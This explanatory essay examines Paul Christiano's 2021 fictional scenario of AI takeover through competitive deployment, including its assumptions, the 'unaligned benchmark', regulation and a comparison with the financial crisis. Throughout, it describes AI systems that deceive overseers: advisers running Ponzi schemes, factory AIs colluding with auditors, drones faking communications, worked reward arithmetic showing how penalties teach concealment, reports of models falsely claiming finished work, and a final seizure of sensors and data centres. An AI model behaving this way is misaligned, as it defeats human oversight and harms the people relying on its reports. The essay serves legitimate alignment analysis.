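# Competitive deployment of poorly understood AI in Paul Christiano's 2021 failure story

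## What the 2021 story is and what it assumes

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* is a short fictional scenario about how people might lose control of artificial intelligence while nearly everything they measure keeps improving. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano posted it on 7 April 2021 on LessWrong, a web forum where people have long discussed AI risk. In the story, companies and governments keep deploying AI systems they can no longer understand, because any company or government that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals.

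Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. The story reflects this work, since every machine in it learns from what people approve of. He also founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and has worked for the US government's AI testing body. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, announced that he was joining its board. He still worries about the competitive pressure he described in 2021. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a series of lectures in Toronto in which he blamed the attitude "if I don't do this, someone else will" for pushing AI companies onward even when they recognise problems.

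Christiano wrote the story some months before he posted it. He was reminded to publish it by the researcher Andrew Critch's post of 31 March 2021, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which describes several ways for humanity to die out with no single person or machine as the cause. Christiano thought the two pieces were similar in many ways. He described his story as informal and as the latest in a long series of attempts, and he credited a wider community that had been refining such stories for years. His 2019 account, *What failure looks like*, is an earlier attempt, with one part on a slow loss of control and another on sudden breakdown. His talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* is set in a similar world that grows too complicated for people to follow.

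In Christiano's story, AI systems take over factories, shipping, construction, investment and weapons design, and a huge boom begins. At first people can follow what the systems are doing. Then the designs and forecasts become too complex for anyone to check, so people judge the systems by results, such as whether products sell, accounts grow and cities stay safe in simulated wars. Some early systems cheat, and engineers respond by penalising the fraud they discover and adding more cameras and audits. Many people find the speed frightening, but no country will halt unless its rival does. Regulations and treaties work, as far as anyone can tell. AIs trained to find and explain dangers issue warnings, but people can no longer tell which ones are true. Finally the AI systems seize the cameras, communications and data centres and kill or stop anyone who would interfere, while the reports meant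 to keep people informed remain perfect.

### Three kinds of alignment

Christiano judges the machines in this story by a definition he published in 2018, in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*. An AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. Later writers call this intent alignment, and it concerns only motive. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its owner likes them, but the owner prefers oranges. The assistant is mistaken but aligned, since it was trying to please the owner. If it had known about the oranges and bought apples to get a better rating, it would have been misaligned. Christiano conceded that the definition is extremely imprecise, because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and even less clear what "what the operator wants" means. When readers asked why he counted the machines in the story as misaligned,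 he gave a more practical test, which is that they take actions they could easily work out to be contrary to their operators' wishes.

The title relies on a different distinction, between outer and inner alignment failure. In an outer alignment failure, a system pursues the objective its developers trained it on, but that objective is not what people wanted. In the story, for example, a financial adviser trained to raise the balance in a client's account puts the client into a Ponzi scheme, and the balance rises until the client tries to withdraw the money. In an inner alignment failure, training produces a system whose goal differs from the training objective. The usual analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, yet people do not try to have as many descendants as possible.

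Christiano does not put much weight on these two terms, which he thinks are less well defined than intent alignment. He added "(outer)" to his title only to flag an assumption about what the machines learn. He says every machine in the story is misaligned in terms of intent.

### The unaligned benchmark

The machines roughly follow a design that Christiano described in March 2018 and called the "unaligned benchmark", a recipe for powerful AI that developers could use without having solved alignment. He called it a benchmark because safer designs have to compete with it. The further a safe system falls short of its performance, the stronger the pressure on everyone to give up on safety and accept the risk. Competition is therefore part of the idea even before rival companies or armies appear in the story.

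The recipe has three components, which developers train in parallel. The first learns to predict what the system will observe after any given action. The second learns to predict how people would score a sequence of actions together with its predicted observations, using people's ratings of the sequences that the system rates as most promising. The third chooses actions, and it learns in roughly the same way as AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program. It searches ahead for the moves that lead to the highest predicted score, then adjusts itself to pick such moves more readily. With powerful enough networks, the system can search through very long plans for the ones people would rate best.

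While the plans are simple, the raters can look at the actions themselves and mark down anything underhand. As the system improves, the reasons for individual actions become incomprehensible, and the raters can only judge whether the consequences look good. The system can make them look good by improving the world or by controlling what reaches the sensors (the cameras, audits, accounts and reports through which people learn how things stand). Christiano argues that controlling the sensors is far less constrained. For a sufficiently capable machine, making the footage of a city look safe may be much easier than making the city safe. Because the system searches for whatever scores highest, it is in effect searching for undetectable tampering.

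Christiano considered two alternatives to what the raters score in the story and thought neither workable. Raters could reward the system for keeping humans in control, but they can at best tell whether people appear to be in control and feel that they are, and a strong optimiser will exploit any gap between appearance and fact. Raters could instead reward good outcomes directly, but they would then have to evaluate the state of the whole world, far into the future, under conditions nobody has experienced. The first option also tends to turn into the second, since the natural way to check whether people were really in control is to see whether they ended up with what they wanted.

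The 2021 story extends this design over a longer period. Its machines look for plans whose outcomes people will judge to be good in hindsight, after the corrected audit has come in and the fraud has surfaced. This is better than judging by this month's numbers, and it rules out crude scams. But the target is still people's judgment, so a deception that nobody ever discovers counts as a good result.

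A milder, related behaviour already exists. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large tasks that are hard to check. The models often left out the difficult parts, said they had finished, and gave long lists of accomplishments that made the work seem thorough. The essay suggests that the main cause is probably poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training, and cites the 2021 story as one account of how stronger versions of the habit might lead to a takeover. The evidence comes mostly from the author's own experience of pushing models near their limits, so it is a poor guide to how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. The author also doubts that the models are acting on a coherent goal, whereas the story requires them to pursue one for years.

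### The assumptions Christiano states

Christiano begins by saying that in the story, alignment is somewhat harder than he expects, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He guesses that the story is at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these axes, meaning he would expect only one or two futures in ten to be that extreme on any one of them. Inner alignment also turns out to be a surprisingly small problem in the story.

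One reader found it odd that the story ends worse than Christiano expects reality to, even though it assumes an unusually competent society and easy inner alignment. Christiano answered that the main difference is time. He expected people in reality to have much longer to work on the problem, at least as measured by how much thinking gets done, and to make far more progress on it than the characters in the story do.

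The story assumes a competent society, which makes catastrophe less likely, and Christiano doubted that assumption. He thought a different family of stories was likely, in which everything is a mess much earlier, with AI systems stealing and committing fraud all over the place, people yelling at each other, and the ways of correcting any of it breaking down. Still, assuming more competence than he expected helps the argument. Because people in the story do fix the early failures, a reader cannot dismiss the ending by saying that sensible people would have fixed them.

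On inner alignment, the story assumes that the systems all generalise "correctly", meaning that as they grow more powerful they keep aiming at what their training rewarded, which is for things to look good to human judgement with some machine assistance. Christiano considered this one of the least realistic parts of the story and sketched two alternatives. A system might come to care about its own training score, in which case it would only have to seize the hardware it runs on and would not need to corrupt every camera in the world. Or it might acquire some unrelated goal and behave well in training to gain power it can use later, in which case it would only have to stop people from taking back the resources it controls. He expected failure to come at a somewhat earlier stage in either variant than in the version he told. He thought the variants would leave more technical ways to avoid failure,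 but that adding or hardening sensors would help much less.

Christiano told the less likely version because outer alignment particularly interested him and a story without hidden goals is simpler. He also thought that the failures it describes contribute to treachery. In his view, people who had stayed well enough informed to survive this story would be in roughly the position needed to catch a treacherous system.

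Christiano guessed that going from a "kind-of-weird" world to one that AI has transformed beyond recognition would take between 3 and 30 years, depending heavily on where one starts counting. The story centres on the three-year case, which he said felt a bit fast. A much faster change would make it much scarier, and a much slower one would give people time to solve the problem. Three years now looks slow given his more recent statements. Gibbs reports that Christiano, in his Toronto lectures, described AI going from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down.

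The plot depends on two more assumptions, which appear in the closing notes. The first is that AI works well enough over long horizons that companies and armies must use it to stay competitive, and that the same ability to plan far ahead makes it dangerous. If AI were worse at this, nobody would be forced to adopt it and it would not corrupt the sensors. The second is that alignment research fails. Christiano says that in such a world a huge amount of work would be going into alignment, much of it by capable AI assistants, but the story leaves that work out. He defends the omission only by saying there is a reasonable chance that the problem isn't very tractable. This is a large omission, since a success in that research would stop the plot halfway.

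### What a scenario can and cannot show

The 2021 story describes people losing control even though AI systems pursue the objectives they were trained on and society repairs each failure as it appears. If this sequence of events is coherent, those two conditions don't guarantee that people will keep control. Readers can check its coherence by asking, at each step, why each actor would behave as described and whether an easier option was available. These questions also help identify which assumptions the outcome depends on most, such as the missing alignment research.

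Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a blog post with its own scenarios, warns that it is more about visualising possibilities than giving arguments, and the same warning applies to Christiano's story. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely, or at best no more likely, because a combination of events can never be more probable than any one of them. A LessWrong reviewer praised Christiano for listing the elements he thought unlikely, saying that this helps stop readers from mistaking detail for plausibility.

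Christiano's percentiles can't be multiplied to get the probability of the story. Multiplying three figures of 10 to 20% would give between 0.1% and 0.8%, but the axes are not independent, since harder alignment makes a bad outcome more likely and a competent society makes it less likely. A percentile also measures how far a world lies from the middle of someone's expectations, not the chance that the story's events occur in that world.

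*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), from the same month as the story, is easier to assess because it sets out the case for concern as six premises. A sceptic can say which one to reject and attach a probability to each. Christiano has given his own estimates outside the story. In December 2021 he told the interview podcast AXRP (2021) that a failure to align AI made the future perhaps 10 or 20% worse in expectation, a figure that already allows for the chance that alignment succeeds. In a discussion of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He described these figures as subjective beliefs and said he had no model that could produce precise estimates. They cover every route to losing control, including the treacherous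 systems that the 2021 story sets aside.

Each part of the story therefore needs its own evidence. The text, read alongside the 2019 account, establishes what Christiano claimed. Formal models of races can test whether rivals would refuse to stop alone, and the arguments among his readers bear on whether misaligned machines or competition between their owners does the damage. Experiments can show whether training on human approval teaches systems to deceive the people giving it, and whether auditors detect the deception. The conduct of AI companies and governments since 2021 comes closest to showing the competitive pressure directly.

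## How deployment outruns understanding in the story

### A boom that people can still follow

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* begins with machine learning running factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. AI assistants write code and help bring AI into industries that have not used it before. Other systems design new factories and the robots that work in them. Automated investors choose companies based on complicated forecasts and on audits by other AI systems. Defence contractors design drones with AI, and the US Department of Defense uses it to decide what to buy.

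Each round of deployment also speeds up the next. AI systems design new AI systems, test variations and order giant computing clusters. Automated investors finance the clusters, robots build them, and new automation lets chipmakers build factories at unprecedented speed. Anyone who wanted to slow the process would therefore have to intervene in several industries at once.

At this stage, Christiano writes, everything still "kind of makes sense to humans". People can see what the money buys, including huge solar farms, but nobody knows whether the boom is a bubble. Investors invest anyway because they are afraid of missing out, and anyone who waits for a full explanation gives up the returns that less careful investors are collecting. This is the first example in the story of competitive pressure, the loss of money or security that an actor faces if it holds back while rivals deploy. The pressure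 on investors is fairly mild, since holding back reduces their profit but does not ruin them.

Governments have more to lose. American defence officials are scared because they have no idea what a war would now look like. Their top priority is still to make sure the boom goes as fast in the United States as in China, because falling even a few years behind could leave the country irrelevant. Their ignorance probably adds to the hurry, since any lag looks dangerous when nobody can tell how big a lead would decide a war.

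Weapons are also the first area in which people plan to do without understanding. During the early boom, they already expect automated systems to manage drones in battles too fast for humans to follow. This is sensible, since a commander who insisted on following every move would lose to one who didn't. In factories and finance, by contrast, people gradually lose their understanding of events without planning to.

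### When people can only look at the results

An engineer can train a factory-designing system by showing its designs to experts and rewarding it for the ones they like. This works only while the experts can explain why one design is better than another. In the story, they no longer know what the robots in a factory are doing or why, and they cannot weigh a design's quality against its cost or its robustness. Arguments about investments come to depend on strange predictions about the whole economy over the next six months, such as how the price of electricity will change. Nobody can picture a war in which each side shoots down billions of drones and jams the other's communications, or a longer one in which each tries to wreck the other's industry.

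In a February 2023 talk on AI takeover, Christiano added a reason why understanding would fall behind. People who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it, and the job it will do, quite well. But AI is likely to take over the work of figuring out how a field operates and how to apply AI to it, and then new systems can be deployed without anyone gaining that understanding. When an audience member objected, Christiano agreed that people would have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there were fewer of them and more human labour went into each deployment. A company in a boom has reasons to deploy more systems with less human labour in each, because human labour is slow and expensive.

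Christiano did not think ignorance was bad in itself. Most people have no idea how an Amazon warehouse works, but they trust that somebody does. In his story, there may be hardly anyone left who knows how things work in the most important fields.

Once people cannot assess the work, they fall back on approving systems whose measured outcomes look good, without understanding how the systems achieve them. Christiano compared this to breeding an animal for how well it performs without studying how it makes decisions. Training on outcomes is similar because people score what happens and not the reasoning behind it.

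Some of the results that people rely on in the story are better evidence than others. A shareholder can spend a dividend, and a customer can use a product. But the balance in an investment account is only a report until the client withdraws the money, and a city's survival in a war game is a report about a simulation. The early failures in the story all occur where people rely on reports like these.

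One LessWrong reader doubted that people would lose their understanding so completely. The reader argued that somebody understands each layer of modern software, even though it is already enormously complex, and that the owner of an incomprehensible mining robot would still receive figures for its output and costs. Christiano replied that such reports are a kind of understanding, but the kind that scares him. He said it is hard to learn about dangers to a whole system from reports on outcomes, and that trying to eliminate near misses might turn them into catastrophes.

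A more ordinary example of the problem comes from the same discussion. An AI designing a car might remove any metal that the crash tests do not require, and people would then die in crashes they would have survived in a conservatively designed car. The failure comes from a gap in the tests rather than from deception. The commenter thought engineers could add the missing test and have a new prototype design within the same week, far faster than human organisations manage. Such quick correction is an advantage of judging by results, at least where the deaths are visible and there is time for a second attempt.

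### Three early failures and how people fix them

The first failures in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* are modest. One is a financial adviser's Ponzi scheme. Regulators eventually shut the fund, but people with bad advisers still lose a lot. In another, a factory's AI colludes with the auditors who value its output, and the fourth-quarter report shows excellent figures with no revenue behind them. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city if the drones can corrupt its outgoing communications to make everything there look fine.

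These machines all understand their tasks. Christiano told a reader that the adviser and the factory system know people will be unhappy when they discover the truth months later, but act anyway. He called such cases alignment warning shots, which are small or medium failures that show a danger before it becomes irreversible. The people in the story take them seriously.

The repairs are easy. If a client eventually discovers a fraud, the adviser gets a large negative reward, and there is enough data about fraud for the models to learn the concept. If someone later corrects an audit, the trainers use the corrected figures and add a large penalty. To find out how a city is doing, commanders check satellites and other indicators as well as the city's own communications. The systems learn to treat good early numbers as only a sign of what they are aiming for, and they now also aim to make sure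 that nothing looks suspicious next year.

People then strengthen the checks by auditing the auditors and training AI systems to predict the readings of many sensors, so that an odd reading will stand out. If somebody threatens an auditor, the cameras in the auditor's office or the recordings of the auditor's email will show it, and if somebody tampers with the link to one camera, a hundred others can record it.

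These are good measures, and a real company should take them, but they also require systems to plan further ahead. An adviser that must avoid any fraud a client might discover next year has to plan at least a year ahead. Christiano told the same reader that the early failures are why people deploy systems that avoid human disapproval over longer and longer periods. A system would also need to plan over long periods to deceive people for a long time.

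### Why a penalty can teach concealment

The following numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose an honest quarterly report earns the factory's AI a reward of 10. Collusion with the auditors earns 15 if nobody ever finds out and −30 if somebody does. If the chance of discovery is p, collusion earns on average

15(1 − p) − 30p = 15 − 45p.

Collusion earns more on average than honesty, which earns 10, only while the chance of discovery is below 1/9, or about 11%. With weak audits that catch 5% of cases, collusion earns an average of 12.75. The owners respond by auditing the auditors, which raises the chance of discovery to 20%. Collusion then earns an average of 6, less than honesty, so the system has reason to stop colluding.

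Now suppose the system can hide its cheating better. This costs 1 to arrange, perhaps because the system also has to forge delivery records, and the new audits catch it only 2% of the time. Cheating this way earns 15 − 0.9 − 1 = 13.1, so it is profitable again.

| What the factory's AI does | Chance of discovery | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | none | 10 |
| Colludes under weak audits | 5% | 12.75 |
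| Colludes under stronger audits | 20% | 6 |
| Colludes and conceals it, at a cost of 1 | 2% | 13.1 |

The owners could try a harsher penalty, but at a 2% chance of discovery it would have to exceed 185, about six times the original, to make the hidden version unattractive. If the chance fell to 0.2%, the penalty would have to be nearly 2,000, and no penalty would deter a fraud that nobody ever finds.

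This calculation leaves out the harm to the shareholders. They might lose 5 or 5,000 from a false report, and the system would make the same choice unless the larger loss made discovery more likely. The trainers want to punish the harm, but they can punish only the frauds they discover, and they end up rewarding the rest. Out of a hundred hidden frauds, 98 go undetected and enter the training record as excellent quarters, each worth 14 after the cost of hiding it, compared with 10 for an honest quarter.

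The arithmetic does not prove that a real system would cheat. It assumes a system that weighs rewards against the risk of discovery, but training might produce one that never considers fraud. Christiano acknowledged in his talk that a system given a low reward for bad behaviour may learn not to behave badly, or may learn to keep anyone from marking the behaviour down. Either lesson would fit the training, and he said it was very unclear which one a system would learn. Researchers have since begun to test this by experiment.

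Christiano used programming to show how far the second lesson could go. A system that writes code might begin by exploiting the simple tests its human reviewers run. If they look more closely, it could falsify the logs that record errors, and then replace the software engineers use to inspect the machine remotely. But he did not expect people to watch a system move through these stages one by one. A half-hearted attempt that people catch is a mistake by the system's own standards, and a capable system would soon recognize that. Visible cheating might therefore stop quite early, whichever lesson the system had learned.

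After the repairs, an owner who sees no fraud for two years may have an honest system or one that has found the 2% method, and the audit results look much the same in both cases. In the talk, Christiano advised being wary of using the worst incidents as training examples. Systems trained not to repeat the bad acts that people were able to correct may learn that a bad act has to be bigger to succeed.

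### From repair to full automation

The checks expand, but the economy grows faster. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, automated factories come to make mostly parts for other automated factories. New industrial centres appear in regions where few people lived, and most of their output goes into construction several steps removed from anything a person will use. Automated research produces machines that humans can test but mostly cannot understand. Academics contribute little to the designs and instead study what the machines do and what they mean for industry.

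The people nominally in charge have less and less to decide. Chief executives choose how to delegate to AI, and they sound well informed only because AI assistants write their talking points. Most people do not know what they have invested in or why. Some regulators stick to old rules that companies work around, some are corrupt, and others adopt policies pushed by AI-assisted lobbyists. Automated procurement systems buy weapons from fully automated contractors, and even the officers who command the resulting army cannot understand it.

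In the story, people hand over the economy to AI through many separate decisions rather than a single one, and each looks reasonable given what competitors are doing. These decisions all rest on Christiano's assumption that such AI is "obligatory if you want to remain competitive". He explained to a reader in the comments that people deploy misaligned machines because they are often useful anyway, and don't replace them with aligned ones because nobody knows how to build an aligned system that is similarly useful. A company can either use a system it does not fully trust or do without one while its competitors go ahead.

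Much of the plot depends on this assumption, and Christiano was not sure of it. In the notes after the story, he asked whether rivalry between the United States and China would lead to very fast adoption, and whether a society could build "crazy factories" in the middle of nowhere that people only pretend to understand. He thought the answer depended partly on regulation. Planning laws, liability and public hostility could slow the boom, but the story gives them little space.

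Competition does not make everyone careless. Christiano told another reader that spending on sensors, and on rare but expensive audits, hardly slows people down compared with AI systems that have no such oversight. These measures are cheap enough to survive in a competitive market, but competition removes the slower work of understanding a system before using it.

Besides rivalry, the boom's large benefits keep deployment going. People get beautiful new homes and excellent products, and for the first time in a while society seems to be changing for the better for everyone. Someone who proposed to stop would be asking people to give up benefits they can see to avoid a harm that nobody can point to. Christiano adds that even in 2020 most people had grown used to not understanding most of what happened around them.

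The visible record of safety also encourages deployment. The war games go well, and when criminals begin to use drones, new rules bring the attacks under control. Carelessly trained systems fall out of use because everyone knows they will betray their owners at once for a better training score. Customers reject systems when they can detect misbehaviour, which steadily improves the record without showing whether the remaining systems are honest or just careful to avoid detection. The people who stay afraid are mostly in the defence establishment and in AI safety. They remember the early systems, and they know that nobody has yet seen the new ones in a real war, which would be over very quickly.

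### A comparison with the financial crisis

One reader wrote that the story reminded them of the run-up to the 2007–08 financial crisis, and that it would read about the same with "AI" replaced by "complex financial product". In the reader's account, banks sold products made out of other products. Even the banks' own specialists admitted they did not fully understand these products, but nobody cared while there was so much money to be made.

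The official American inquiry, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, supports much of this. Its January 2011 report concluded that financial firms had created and traded mortgage securities without examining them, and sometimes knowing they were faulty. The chapter *The CDO Machine* describes the product at the centre of the trouble, the collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. Banks had already pooled home loans and divided the pools into slices, with some slices first in line for the borrowers' payments and others last. The riskier slices were hard to sell, so banks pooled those too and sliced the new pool. Rating agencies gave most of it their highest grade, triple-A. The agencies reasoned that if one security in the pool failed, another was very unlikely to fail at the same time.

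Investors then relied on the triple-A grade instead of examining the securities, much as people in Christiano's story rely on good results. Wing Chau, who managed CDOs, told the Commission that the consistency of the ratings had lulled him and many other investors. Michael Lamont, who had helped run Deutsche Bank's CDO business, said it was not his job to decide whether the agencies' models rested on sound assumptions. Senior executives knew even less. According to HousingWire, a mortgage-industry news site, Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive until 2007, testified that $40 billion of top-rated securities on a $2 trillion balance sheet would not have drawn his attention. It also reported that Stanley O'Neal, Merrill Lynch's chief executive, was "startled" by the amount his company held in mortgage-related securities, $30.4 billion.

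Competition helped to keep the business going. In *The Madness*, another chapter of its report, the Commission describes new CDO managers crowding into the market while fees fell. Chau said that fees for CDOs built from middle-ranking slices halved over time, and managers could keep up their income by producing more of them. PIMCO, a large investment firm, stopped taking on new deals, partly because the quality of the loans was getting worse, but the market continued without it. At an industry conference where a PIMCO director also spoke, an executive at a rival firm said it was a "cop-out" to give up a profitable deal for moral reasons.

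Prince gave the best-known description of this kind of pressure in mid-2007, when he said that while the music was playing, "you've got to get up and dance". Naked Capitalism's *Citigroup's Chuck Prince confirms that risky behavior drives out prudent* (2010) makes clear that he was talking about loans for corporate buyouts, not mortgages, so the remark is evidence about the mood in banking more than about CDOs.

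The financial crisis is weaker evidence that companies had no choice. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission judged that it was avoidable. Regulators had ample power and did not use it, and pay schemes rewarded quick deals with little regard for later losses. PIMCO gave up fees when it withdrew, whereas a country that halted alone in Christiano's story would accept military irrelevance.

People could also still understand the products if they tried. The investor Michael Burry studied the new adjustable-rate mortgages and concluded that trouble would come in about two years, when borrowers on two-year introductory rates needed to refinance. He bought credit default swaps, contracts that would pay him if the mortgage securities failed. Others made similar bets, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission records that they made very large profits. Later in the story, a sceptic who takes a factory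 apart finds only incomprehensible machinery, so has nothing to base such a bet on.

Above all, the losses became visible. House prices fell, borrowers across the country stopped paying, and securities that were supposed to fail independently failed together. Some firms concealed their debts for a while, but they could not produce the missing mortgage payments, and the securities had no ability to hide losses themselves. Firms such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, which had believed their own models and kept the supposedly safest slices, lost the most. The exposure of these losses resembles the Ponzi scheme early in Christiano's story, where the client eventually asks for the money and finds that it is gone. By the end of the story, however, the machines control the records that would reveal a loss.

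## How regulation succeeds and still fails in the story

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, governments make rules against the most frightening uses of AI and those uses become rare, but AI systems take over anyway. Christiano's few paragraphs on regulation are important to his argument because many readers will expect the law to prevent a takeover.

### How the drone rules work

Most people in the story stay well away from the automated economy, but drones fly everywhere the law allows. Eventually, drones can do serious harm that nobody can trace to a legal person, meaning a human, company or other body that a court can hold responsible. Courts cannot fine an unknown owner, so the usual deterrent disappears. Every city then needs automated defences, because drones come to steal, kidnap and extort wherever defences are missing or sloppy.

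Until then, a town could refuse to build automated factories and only end up poorer. Now it has to adopt the defences and keep them as good as the attackers' machines, even if it never wanted to compete. Christiano adds that life never gets quite this terrifying, because people see the danger coming and try very hard to fix it. They can act on predicted harm before a massacre happens.

New regulations provide a lasting fix by making attacks traceable, though people don't really understand how the regulations or the surveillance behind them work. They know there are a lot more cameras and some complicated bookkeeping, and that somebody will have to pay if a drone damages their city.

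Christiano explained in more detail in the comments how such a system might work, while discussing how people could protect themselves from manipulation. Whenever he dealt with a physical system, he would want somebody to be legally liable for its behaviour or to have put down a deposit, and enough monitoring to be confident that this person would pay. Today the state usually provides this protection, and sometimes private security does. He pointed out that such penalties help even when the defender notices an attack only afterwards, or catches only some attacks, because attackers still use up resources.

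The rules affect AI systems through their owners. Suppose a delivery company's drone injures somebody. The surveillance system traces the drone to the company, the company pays, and its engineers count the payment as a loss when they train the next system. That system learns to avoid actions that predictably lead to such losses. Christiano writes that this in effect feeds the harm back into the reward function (the rule that scores a system's behaviour in training) of every AI in the world. Nobody has to program each machine with specific bans, such as one on kidnapping. Liability law is supposed to influence people in much the same way, by making them pay for the harm they cause others.

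Regulation works, at least at first. Christiano says that while people were building these checks, they still understood what was happening in the world, and there was little risk of something bad going unreported. So when reports of drone attacks fell, the attacks had very probably fallen too.

But like the penalties for fraud, these payments are due only when somebody traces the harm, so the company's AI can avoid them by either preventing injuries or hiding them. In a city full of cameras that people installed and understand, flying safely is much easier than hiding an injury. That may change once machines build the cameras, keep the accounts and enforce the law. The factory earlier in the story colluded with its auditors over a single report, whereas the drone rules give every AI system in the world a reason to keep harm from being recorded. By the end, the systems that maintain the checks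 have no real goal except that nobody reports a problem.

### The condition that rules must not cost competitiveness

People keep upgrading the drone rules, which come to depend on complex relationships between autonomous companies, automated regulators and automated police, and on complete inventories of everyone who could build a lethal drone. Christiano says none of this significantly reduces US competitiveness. People can tell whether a proposal would reduce it, and they strongly prefer to get what they want without becoming less competitive.

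If two rules would both stop the kidnappings with the same measured result, and one of them would slow the economy, people choose the other. This preference is not a refusal to give up growth for safety. Christiano does not say what people would do if every effective rule slowed the economy, and they might well accept one. In the story they never have to decide, since rules that don't slow the economy keep working.

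The preference excludes almost anything that takes human time. As an invented example, suppose two rival economies both double in size every year. If one adopts surveillance that costs 2% of its output, it falls about eleven days behind. Suppose it instead requires engineers to understand each new generation of machines before anyone builds it, and this takes as long as designing the machines did. If growth depends on new generations of machines, that economy will double only every two years. After three years it will be 2.8 times its original size, while its rival will be eight times its original size. It will then be eighteen months behind, and the gap will still be growing. American officials in the story think that being even a few years behind could make their country irrelevant.

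Requiring engineers to understand new designs also slows development more over time. If they need four weeks to study a design that took four weeks to produce, the requirement halves the speed of development. Once AI can produce a design in one week, the same four weeks of study cut the speed to a fifth. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that newer machines are no harder to understand. A country that delays the requirement until it feels necessary will find that it slows development far more than it would have at the start.

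More measurement is easy to introduce, as the early audits were, because an automated inspector can work as fast as the factory it inspects. The state can therefore add cameras, ledgers and inventories almost without limit, as long as AI runs them. Each addition gives people another reassuring figure but also makes them rely on a machine they don't understand.

A forecast can show how much output a country would lose by making its factories wait for human engineers, but no comparable figure shows what people lose when they stop understanding the factories, at least until something goes wrong. An official who had to choose would be weighing the forecast against a concern that was hard to defend while every safety figure was improving.

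The United States would lose no ground if China slowed down equally, so the preference described in the story does not rule out a joint halt, provided that the two countries could agree on one and verify it.

The way governments regulate in the story is most believable for weapons and the industries that supply them. It is less believable for housing or consumer goods, where a government could insist on slower and more understandable methods without much military risk. Governments often give up a lot for safety when their country's independence is not at stake. For instance, they make drug companies spend years on trials even if patients in another country get a medicine sooner. Christiano does not separate military from civilian industries, and in his story the same factories and supply chains seem to serve both, which would make it harder to slow down only the civilian part.

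### Treaties and the weaker parts of the law

States in the story also sign treaties to prevent some of the worst offences. People again judge by results. They can tell that the treaties more or less work, because no one is dying, but they can't tell what the treaties really do. Academics discuss the treaties and sometimes propose slight improvements, much as they might study a complex biological system they have little hope of understanding.

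A reader asked how anybody could tell that no one was dying. The reader already felt at the mercy of news sources, and thought horrible things could be happening all over the world without their knowing. The objection is weaker for deaths close to home, because people notice when a neighbour disappears, even without a camera. They can't check on deaths abroad this way, and a treaty between states is largely about those deaths.

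Even a perfectly accurate count of deaths would be a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. The main part of the story may last only about three years. If the treaties left a 30% chance of a devastating war every year, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of three years without one (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). A quiet year is good evidence that the rules against drone kidnappings work, since kidnappings would be frequent if the rules failed, but it is poor evidence about a war that would happen only once.

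Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could check compliance by visiting each other's sites because they knew what a missile launcher looked like. In Christiano's story, people can no longer tell a weapons factory from an ordinary one without asking another AI system, so human inspectors would not know what to count.

The law does much worse in other areas, where it suffers from outdated rules, corruption and AI-assisted lobbying. Christiano covers all three in a single sentence and doesn't say why the drone rules avoid these problems. The most likely reason is that everybody fears drones and can tell whether the attacks have stopped, whereas voters wouldn't recognise anyone as a victim of a bad rule about factory accounts.

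The lobbying is probably the most serious of these weaknesses, because it can look like good government. Regulators who cannot assess a policy themselves have to rely on forecasts and explanations that seem convincing. An AI system that learns from which policies succeed will get better at producing these, whether or not the policies are any good. This is harder to expose than corruption, because the officials are honestly following the best advice available.

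### Doubts that society would cope this well

Many readers will think Christiano overestimates people's competence, and he partly agrees in his notes. The reader who wrote the first long comment on the story went further and called society's competence its biggest implausibility so far. With so many people building AI, this reader expected some to make systems that did not even try to look good to human judges. Some AI scientists seemed to believe that a curious AI would turn out fine, and others thought it right for machines to replace humanity. Christiano replied that such systems do exist in his story but account for only a minority of the competitive pressure.

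The same reader asked why the story has war games but no wars, since rapid technological change tempts states to gamble on a temporary advantage and seventy years without a major war might have been luck. Christiano said he had mostly extended the recent trend. He allowed that a hot war might come before the main events, which would then take less time, as people experience it, than those seventy years. His answer makes a peaceful interval possible, but it gives little reason to think that a period of such upheaval would be as peaceful as the decades before it.

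Another reader wondered what would stop nations and political factions from driving everyone insane with AI propaganda. Christiano replied that AI in the story is still aligned enough to defend people against it, so most of them never see such material. Later in the exchange he was less confident. He thought the problem might be too hard for civilisation to cope with, though it did not seem particularly hard in principle. He compared it to cybersecurity, which is not very comforting, because organisations often fail to take precautions they know about.

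In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a version in which institutions cope badly. His default picture of disaster used to resemble Christiano's 2019 account, with AI systems scheming against people much earlier. His median scenario for a catastrophe is now messier, though he thinks AI could also plausibly go very well.

In Hobbhahn's scenario, the United States has passed no major law on the safety of the most advanced AI, and Europe has weakened its requirements so much that they could not meaningfully prevent a catastrophe. Governments have set up AI safety institutes but never given them much money or a strong mandate. At least three companies are within six months of each other, so none of them will pause. AI then takes between six months and three years to go from transforming the economy to far exceeding human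 abilities. War, deliberate misuse, a seizure of power by a company or a country, and an AI takeover all become serious possibilities at about the same time. One of them happens, and every actor blames another for forcing it to act as it did.

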